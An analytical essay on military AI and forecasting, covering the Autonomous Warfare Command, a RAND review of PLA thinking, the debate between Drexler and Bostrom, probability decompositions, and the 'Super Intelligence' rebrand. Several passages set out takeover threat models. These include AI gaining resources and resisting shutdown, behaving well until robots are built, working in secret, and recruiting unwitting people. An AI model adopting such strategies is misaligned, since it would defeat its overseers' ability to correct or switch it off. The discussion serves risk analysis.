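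Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is mainly an attempt to shorten the adoption lag, although its name suggests a large step towards delegation. It would be the twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress has to authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if no law is ready. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. A four-star officer will be in charge, and nothing in the mission puts an AI in charge of strategy.

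Delegation might go further in cyber operations. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that US Army Cyber Command is in the early stages of developing autonomous AI agents, mainly for offensive missions. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, calls this incredibly dangerous and says AI systems have already knowingly attacked unintended targets. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, so its senior review would not cover these agents, although other rules might.

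### What Chinese military writers discuss

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND review by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (March 2026), is the best recent guide to Chinese thinking. It examines more than 100 journal and news articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Most of the research it covers concerns the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and logistics is the second most common subject.

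Two writers from an air defence brigade, for example, describe software that would publish a list of targets and assign each to the most suitable weapon, much as a taxi app assigns drivers. The software would complete the kill chain "autonomously", so these officers are at least willing to imagine delegating a good deal to it. But the review found only concepts for faster decisions and cooperating machines, and no evidence that Chinese forces had put them into practice. Reports of AI in warehouses and supply were much more concrete.

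The Chinese writers worry about scarce battlefield data, hacking, deception and officers who miss whatever the AI does not show them. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College points out that an AI model cannot take responsibility, so its users must decide who is accountable. The writers say little about uncontrolled AI, escalation or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Wang and colleagues cannot tell whether this is due to secrecy, a lack of interest or a belief that civilian researchers should handle such subjects. The omission is therefore poor evidence that China would let an AI run a war, though it does suggest that China's published military debate takes place mostly within the enabler model.

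Wang and colleagues recommend watching whether the Chinese military uses advanced AI to make up for its commanders' weaknesses. The military has long complained of "five incapables" among its officers, meaning that some struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. A good AI planner could help with all five. But an officer who cannot judge a situation also cannot judge the AI's plan for it, and may approve whatever the AI proposes. The AI could then gain a great deal of practical authority without any change in the rules.

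The Communist Party's wish for political control might prevent this. Wang and colleagues found no article about making military AI "politically reliable", perhaps because the articles' writers take it for granted. A party that distrusted its officers' judgment might welcome an obedient machine, but it might also distrust the machine.

### Speed, rivalry and control

The case for delegating strike decisions to machines starts with speed. If one side can find and strike targets before the other can react, the slower side has to adapt. Wang and colleagues expect that China's rivals might speed up their own kill chains, or try to deceive or disrupt China's. As the machines get faster, the person who approves each strike accounts for a larger share of the delay. A commander who would prefer to keep human approval may drop it for fear that the enemy has already done so.

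Drexler accepts this for tactics, where missile defence and financial trading already depend on machine speed, but not for strategy. An AI that could make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, and leaders would usually have time to choose between them. Leaders could also approve fast responses in advance. For example, American nuclear strategy was deliberated over decades but provides for a very rapid counterstrike. Drexler expects leaders to keep their authority if they lose little by doing so.

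Commanders also have a personal interest in control, because they answer for what goes wrong and a program cannot be held responsible in their place. The American rules and Liu's remarks about responsibility suggest that officials in both countries take this seriously, at least in what they publish.

Drexler's argument is convincing for the decision to start or end a war, but less so for campaigns, which fall between what he calls tactics and what he calls strategy. Suppose an AI can revise a campaign plan every ten minutes, but its commander needs two hours to study and approve a revision. An enemy that let a similar AI issue orders directly could change its plan twelve times in those two hours. The commander could approve a strategy that gave the AI wide freedom to adapt, as Drexler suggests for extraordinary circumstances. But if that freedom became routine, the AI would be running most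 of the campaign under a strategy chosen by a human.

Much of this speed would be wasted on forces that cannot use it. An armoured brigade and its fuel trucks cannot change direction every ten minutes. Delegation should therefore go furthest with drones and cyber operations, and least far with decisions that move whole armies or widen a war.

Leaders could also lose control gradually because the AI's advice was good. If ministers overruled a superhuman planner ten times and regretted it nine times, they would probably stop overruling it. They would still have the authority to refuse its advice but would hardly ever use it. This could happen at a human pace, so Drexler's point about having time to choose does not resolve this problem.

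### Goals that no human gave

Bostrom and other AI-risk researchers argue that many goals would give a capable AI reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve those goals. Drexler replies that this does not hold for every goal. A system that has to design one bridge with a fixed budget gains little from taking over a power station. He also argues that developers select systems for efficiency, so training should remove activity that does not help with the task.

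The CoinRun program exposes a weakness in the point about efficiency. Running right was an efficient way to get the coin throughout training, so selection did not remove it. The two goals led to different behaviour only when the coin moved. Planning a campaign is also a less bounded task than designing a bridge. Military planners have to gain resources, deceive opponents and keep their own forces from being disabled, and an AI trained to do this well would be practising the behaviour that worries Bostrom. This doesn't show that it would use those skills against its owners, but it makes Drexler's reassurance weaker for war than for engineering.

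Independent goals affect how fast military change could happen because much of the delay in adopting a system comes from a state deciding to trust it and fitting it into an organisation. An AI acting without permission would not have to wait for either.

Suppose a state needs one year to approve an AI-controlled force, three to integrate it and two to build the equipment, for a total of six years. An AI acting for itself could skip approval and integration, so it would need only two years if it could build as fast as a government. But it would probably have to work in secret, and if secrecy made building three times slower, it would also need six years. A purely digital attack might need no new equipment, so the AI could begin almost at once.

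The defence analyst replies that such an AI would still need people, machines and supplies. Its computers need electricity and repairs, and its owners could try to turn them off. An army needs far more support than the computers do. Chinese military engineers cited by Wang and colleagues call the speed of logistics a critical bottleneck even for forces that use AI. They hope that humanoid robots will one day deliver supplies and repair equipment, but list energy supply, motion control and unreliable algorithms as obstacles. A government can order its soldiers to drive supply trucks, but an AI without such authority would have to buy or steal each truck, or persuade someone to provide it.

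This is a strong reply to the idea of an AI openly fighting a state with its own army, but a weaker one to the idea of an AI that uses other people's resources. Bostrom's concern, as Drexler summarises it, is that even a system that only answers questions might recruit people as unwitting tools. An AI could also behave well until governments had built what it needed, as in *AI 2027*'s takeover ending. In that case, the adoption lag would still slow the AI, because it would have to wait for those governments to build and connect the robots.

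Drexler thinks defenders could have far greater resources than a rogue AI for intelligence, planning and physical force. They would have this advantage only if they had already adopted the necessary systems. The effect of slow adoption on the danger would therefore depend on which systems were delayed. If a state took fifteen years to put its weapons under AI control, a rogue system would have fewer weapons to seize in the meantime. An equally long delay in replacing vulnerable software would leave more of it open to attack.

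## Where the two sides answer different questions

Many writers on military AI address either whether anyone will build a superhuman AI or what it would do to war, but not both. On 24 November 2025 Perry World House, a centre for international affairs at the University of Pennsylvania, published essays by Weisiger and Lindsay that advise against alarm about AGI. Weisiger says he is not equipped to judge how likely AGI is, and asks only what it would do if somebody built it. Lindsay puts its chance of appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". If a company unveiled a superhuman strategist tomorrow, Lindsay would lose his main reason for calm, but Weisiger's argument would be unaffected.

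Writers who hold the strategic-actor model tend to leave the opposite gap. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence is coming soon, and Zweibelson largely takes it for granted, but neither explains in any detail how an armed force would test, manufacture and deploy what the AI designed. If Lindsay describes it fairly, Henry Kissinger's last book, written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others, has the same gap. Its chapter on security assumes that AGI will be decisive because it can out-think, out-manoeuvre and out-fight people. But out-thinking an enemy does not guarantee out-fighting one, and Weisiger's essay is largely about that difference. Aschenbrenner could be right about when superintelligence will arrive even if Weisiger is right that it would change less than people expect.

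### Lindsay's "approximately zero"

Lindsay accepts that AI will beat people at many specific tasks, as it already does at chess and Go, but he rejects the idea of a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. His main reason comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". Lindsay thinks this is still true of language models. In his view, they cannot make the meaningful moral and institutional commitments that military judgment depends on.

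He also distrusts the people who predict AGI, because AI companies and defence contractors can sell products by promising paradise or warning of a Chinese victory. This is a good reason to check their claims, but it does not make the claims false.

In the following year AI produced the mathematical proofs and the translated 500,000-line program that Genewein and colleagues cite, and the best models probably caught up with human superforecasters. None of this amounts to AGI as Lindsay defines it, but it is evidence against his view. How far it should move him depends on how sure he was to begin with. Suppose such results were ten times as likely in a world on course for AGI by 2041 as in one that was not. Someone who had put the chance of AGI at 5 per cent should then raise it to 34 per cent, but someone who had put it at 0.1 per cent should raise it only to 1 per cent. Lindsay compares the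 remaining chance of AGI to the chance that quantum mechanics will turn the planet into a giant baby, and almost no evidence could move a person who really started from there. That is a lot of confidence about 15 years of engineering, especially as he says he cannot do justice to the underlying questions in a short essay.

The strategic-actor model does not need AGI in Lindsay's sense, which requires a machine to have commitments. An AI without commitments could still plan campaigns and design sensors better than any person, with a government supplying the aims. Even if Lindsay is right that no machine will ever care who wins a war, a superhuman planner could still be likely.

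### Splitting a forecast into parts

One way to find out where two people disagree is to split their forecasts. Call an AI "actor-type" if it can do the work of strategists, planners and weapons researchers at a superhuman level. Let "transformation" mean that by 2045 AI has enabled one great power to defeat another that it could not have defeated in 2026. Then:

P(transformation) = P(actor-type AI) × P(transformation given it) + P(no such AI) × P(transformation without it)

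Here are three forecasters with invented numbers:

| Forecaster | Chance of actor-type AI | Chance of transformation given it | Chance of transformation without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 46% |
| B | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 13% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 13% |

For A, the sum is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.46. B doubts the technology as Lindsay does, but less strongly. C expects the technology but, like Weisiger, thinks it would have a much smaller effect than A predicts.

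B and C give similar totals but disagree on almost everything that matters for policy. Nearly three-quarters of B's 13 per cent comes from ordinary AI, so B would mostly want the armed forces to adopt existing tools well. C thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that superhuman AI will exist and leave the military balance much as it was. Governments would then still have to deal with its effects on crime, jobs and terrorism, and with the danger of losing control of it. B puts the chance of that outcome at only 1.5 per cent and would hardly prepare for it.

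They would also react differently to news. If a company proved that it had actor-type AI, B's forecast would jump from 13 to 70 per cent, while C's would rise only to 15. B should therefore seek early warning of what AI companies are building, but C would learn more from trials of how much a brilliant plan helps a real brigade.

The difference could decide whether a country went to war. Pruet and colleagues consider a state that is permanently behind in AI and must choose between waiting and attacking its rival's AI programme. It has little reason to attack if the benefits of AI come gradually, but much more if they come abruptly and are decisive. Suppose an attack would do the weaker state 30 units of harm and certainly remove the danger, while a transformation led by its rival would do 100. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of such a transformation through actor-type AI is above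 30 per cent. A puts that chance at 42 per cent, C at 9 and B at 3.5. After the company's announcement, a government that shared B's beliefs would put it at 70 per cent and want to attack, while one that shared C's would put it at 15 and wait. In reality an attack might fail or start a nuclear war, so the threshold should be much higher, but B's view could still be more dangerous than C's on the day of the announcement.

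The total can hide both agreement and disagreement about outcomes. Suppose a fourth forecaster thinks actor-type AI is as unlikely as B does, but gives ordinary AI a 45 per cent chance of transforming war. This forecaster holds the enabler model but reaches the same total as A, 46 per cent.

C's figure of 0.15 is the product of two probabilities, the chance that a state fields what its AI designs in time and the chance that this changes the balance once fielded. Someone who worries about procurement might put these at 0.2 and 0.75, while someone persuaded by Weisiger might put them at 0.75 and 0.2. Doubling the chance of timely fielding would raise the first person's estimate from 0.15 to 0.3, but even certain fielding would raise the second person's only to 0.2.

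The formula treats actor-type AI as something that either exists or does not. Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few areas, such as cyber security. A system that was superhuman at hacking but mediocre at commanding forces would not fit either half of the formula well, so a forecaster would need a third case. The arrival date also matters, because an AI that arrived in 2044 could hardly transform much by 2045.

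### What is being dated

Forecasters often seem to disagree about timing because they are predicting different events. Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. Ding and Dafoe's comparison of AI with electricity puts a military transformation around the 2050s. Both could be right, since Brundage is predicting when AI will have a capability, while Ding and Dafoe are predicting when it will change how armed forces fight. A third date, when an armed force has the new systems in service, falls between the two.

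Code-breaking shows how far apart such dates can be. According to Pruet and colleagues, Peter Shor published a method in 1994 for breaking common encryption with a quantum computer. The US standards institute announced a competition for replacement codes in 2015, and organisations need many more years to switch to them. But an enemy can copy encrypted messages now and read them once it has such a computer. The harm from a new capability can therefore begin before the capability exists, and neither a capability date nor a fielding date would show this.

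A small improvement in capability can also have a sudden effect. Pruet and colleagues describe plans that look attractive until a certain number of decisions have passed and then turn out to be traps. Suppose a supply route works well for eight decisions and leads to encirclement at the ninth. A staff that can reliably think eight decisions ahead will take the route, and one that can reliably think nine ahead will avoid it. An enemy that sees further ahead than the staff could set such traps on purpose. Results in the field could therefore change abruptly even while planning ability improved steadily.

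Pruet and colleagues think the date when much more capable AI arrives now matters less than people suppose. They write that much of the argument has narrowed to whether it is two years away or ten, and that both are very short times for security institutions. This is true for someone designing a treaty or a submarine, but less so for a commander who must decide whether to retrain a staff now or wait for a better system.

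### Likely outcomes, worst cases and beliefs

Weisiger asks about the "likely implications" of AGI, whereas Mitre's list includes a cyber weapon so good that its victim could not retaliate in kind. Mitre can include this weapon without thinking it likely, just as governments pay for nuclear submarines to deter an attack they consider very improbable. Weisiger's essay is a good guide to what AGI would probably do, but it is not enough for a planner who has to guard against the worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

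Some worst cases, however, do not favour the strategic-actor model. Lindsay fears that leaders will expect too much of AI and stumble into long wars that it fails to win, or that investors will suddenly lose faith in it and cause a financial crisis. Pruet and colleagues add that a country could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong path. A government that prepares only for superintelligence ignores these dangers, though the ones Mitre describes are a reason not to prepare only for better logistics software.

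What AI can do is also a separate question from what leaders believe it can do. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on those beliefs. A state might attack because it feared that its rival would soon be capable of a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. Weisiger expects such wars to be unlikely only to the extent that policymakers share his conclusions, so one could still start even if he is right about the battlefield.

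Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states have to guess at each other's progress, so faster and more open development might make the world safer. Brundage answers that speed is itself a danger because competitors cut corners on safety. A race could easily reduce the risk that states misjudge their rivals, which is Kreps's main concern, while increasing the risk of badly made systems, which is Brundage's.

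### Who has to prove what

Plummer wants the Pentagon to have "extraordinary confidence" that AI is revolutionary and will soon be reliable in war before it reorganises the armed forces around it. Besides the Army's nuclear battle groups of the 1950s, he points to Future Combat Systems, an Army programme of the early 2000s built around automated and unmanned formations. The technology did not mature, and the programme cost tens of billions of dollars before it was cancelled. He also mentions a test in which marines hid inside a cardboard box to approach an autonomous weapon, and its sensors failed to detect them.

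The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that nobody knows whether AGI is possible or whether people could control it, but that policymakers should still take precautions against the worst outcomes before it is too late.

These positions concern different decisions. Plummer is asking whether to rebuild an army, while the Dispatch article is about whether to build, or prepare for, something that might escape control. A person could consistently demand strong evidence before doing either, but it is a mistake to apply the standard of proof for one decision to the other. The cardboard box example is a good reason not to replace an infantry brigade with robots this year, but it doesn't justify leaving data centres poorly guarded, because an AI that a spy might steal from them could be dangerous even if it couldn't recognise a marine.

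Cheap, reversible preparations need less proof than either model does. Plummer himself recommends replacing the Pentagon's outdated computer systems and running more field experiments now, so the armed forces will be ready if the revolution comes.

### What security leaders told OpenAI

For their February 2026 paper, Pruet and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, including the former US national security adviser H. R. McMaster, RAND's president Jason Matheny, Michael Horowitz, and three senior figures from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Most had worked for the American government or its laboratories, and one is OpenAI's own chief economist. The interviews are therefore a good record of views on AI in Washington but contain little about views in Beijing. No interviewee was confident that they could predict AI's effects on security or that they knew the best course of action.

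The interviewees often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig compares an unprepared military to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. The food is already on the table, so the comparison describes what happens once capable AI exists. Danzig still treats the problem as urgent, and his 2025 RAND paper on AI and cyber security is subtitled "The Fierce Urgency of Now".

Jack Shanahan complained that leaders hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Both claims are about what AI can do. An official could believe both, since the first is a prediction about future systems and the second describes a weak chatbot. Neither helps the official estimate how long the Air Force would take to use a good system.

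Another interviewee thought leaders lacked "visceral belief" in AI rather than information about it. Pruet and colleagues suggest giving officials places to experiment safely. Experimenting would teach them what current tools can do and how hard adoption is, but it could mislead them about later systems. A minister who saw a chatbot fail at planning supplies in 2026 might still believe AI couldn't do it after later systems could.

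From this work Pruet and colleagues draw up a list of 12 technical uncertainties, in three groups:

- **Force and deterrence.** When and how will AI speed up militarily important science? How far will it lower the cost of cyber, chemical and biological attacks? What would enable it to exceed people at devising strategy, courses of action and negotiating tactics?
- **National resources.** Will computing power become a decisive resource? How much will the computing power available for running AI affect growth and military advantage? How much computing and research will it take to reach the key thresholds, and how will the costs change?
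- **Understanding rivals.** Can AI work out secrets from public information? How good will its insights be when an enemy is trying to deceive it? How far will it shorten decisions in complex operations, make discoveries that outsiders cannot observe, and predict or shape people's behaviour?

The list is useful because most of its questions have measurable answers. But none of the 12 questions is about how long an armed force takes to absorb a new system, even though the interviewees so often stressed adoption. Pruet and colleagues chose uncertainties that AI companies could help reduce, and those companies know more about models than about armies. Complete answers would reveal a lot about whether actor-type AI is coming and what it could invent, but someone at the Pentagon would have to supply the information about adoption.

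Pruet and colleagues warn that uncertainty may have produced "false stability", in which governments put off costly changes because nobody can show that they are necessary. Plummer would presumably call some of that delay prudent. Either description can fit the same budget, and only later events will show which was right.

### Calling all AI "Super Intelligence"

The US government made the two models harder to tell apart with Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name was an existing term of art, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* a week before the order, when Trump was already promoting the name. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the only consultation the order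 cites is a poll of Trump's social media followers, in which 65 per cent preferred the name to "superior intelligence". Stanciuc reports that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that the old name implies these tools merely copy human thinking.

The order renames AI "Super Intelligence" (SI) but keeps the existing statutory definition, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. That definition covers computer systems that work towards goals set by people and produce predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. A program that forecasts demand for spare parts therefore counts as SI. An AI that pursued goals no human gave it, which is what many researchers fear most from superintelligence, fits the definition poorly, if at all. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days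 to propose a new definition to Congress.

The Pentagon followed on 13 November by renaming its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes its head, Cameron Stanley, promising to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain". The office's tasks also include enabling an "SI-First" military. Its existing programmes continue, including Maven and a data platform, and *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) notes that the new term does not mark a technological milestone. A reader of Aschenbrenner, however, would take phrases such as "sovereign Super Intelligence" and "decisive military superiority" to mean a superhuman strategist and a disarmed rival.

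This confusion can distort a forecast. A and B both give transformation a 70 per cent chance if actor-type AI exists. An official who believed that the Pentagon already had "super intelligence" would set the first term of the formula to 1 and conclude from either forecast that transformation was 70 per cent likely. Foreign governments could make the same mistake. Most would probably recognise that the name is misleading, because they have analysts who can read an executive order, but Mueller's point about beliefs is a reason not to make their work harder.

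Existing laws, contracts and regulations still use the term "artificial intelligence". According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the Treasury and the State Department are among the agencies that have retitled their chief AI officers as chief SI officers. But in December, Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) found that some agencies still used "AI". Anyone who counts military AI projects from public documents will have to search for both terms and check that they have not counted the same project twice.

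Such counts have become harder to make for another reason. Vincent reports that the renamed office's website now lists only two of its leaders, and that spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven. People measuring how quickly the Pentagon is adopting AI have lost some of their evidence, while the office's new name implies that adoption has produced something extraordinary.

### RAND's five problems

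The best-known attempt to separate the questions is the list of five "hard national security problems" that Mitre presented to the US Senate in March 2025. The list is based on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd.

| Problem | What could happen | Part of the debate it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | AGI suddenly gives one state a decisive weapon, such as a disabling cyber attack | The strategic-actor model |
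| Systemic shifts | States that adopt AGI widely gain power over those that do not | The enabler model |
| Empowered nonexperts | A "malicious mentor" talks an amateur through making a dangerous weapon | Who can do harm, whatever happens between great powers |
| Artificial entities | An AI acts outside human control and resists being turned off | Independent goals |
| Instability | States misjudge each other's AI and arm or attack too early | Beliefs about AI |

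The list is useful because it keeps readers from mistaking an argument against one problem for an argument against all of them. Fearon's doubts about a disarming nuclear strike count against some wonder weapons, but he expects AGI to spread weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups. On systemic shifts, Mitre cites Horowitz's historical work to support the view that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first. An official can therefore take both models seriously, the enabler model when planning budgets and the strategic-actor model when guarding against surprise.

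Some cases fall between the categories. Amodei's "virtual Bismarck", an AI that helps a government win one dispute after another, could produce a systemic shift by advising a few leaders, without the wide adoption that Mitre has in mind. It is not a weapon and need not escape control. Mitre's definition of AGI also covers both human-level and superhuman systems, which could have different effects. A million AI systems as capable as average analysts might shift the balance of power through the quantity of their work, but they would be much less likely to invent a wonder weapon than a system that surpassed every human scientist.

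The list also omits how likely each problem is, and the likelihoods depend on one another. Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse. A government that hurried to build a wonder weapon before its rival might skip safety tests, as Brundage fears, and so make an uncontrolled AI more likely. Assigning each problem to a separate office would hide this connection.

Mitre, Horowitz and their co-editors took a looser approach in RAND's collection on the AGI race. They found that most of their contributors' definitions of AGI include "a degree of autonomy", along with general ability at or above the human level. These definitions combine ability with permission to act, so a superhuman adviser with no authority might not count as AGI.

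RAND has also tried fixing one part of the question by assumption. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which give participants a crisis on the way to a transformative AI future. With someone playing the national security adviser, they work out what the crisis means for the United States. Nobody can avoid the problem by saying that AGI will never come, so a sceptic like Lindsay and a believer like Aschenbrenner could usefully take part in the same game. They would discuss what to do if the AI existed and leave aside whether it will.
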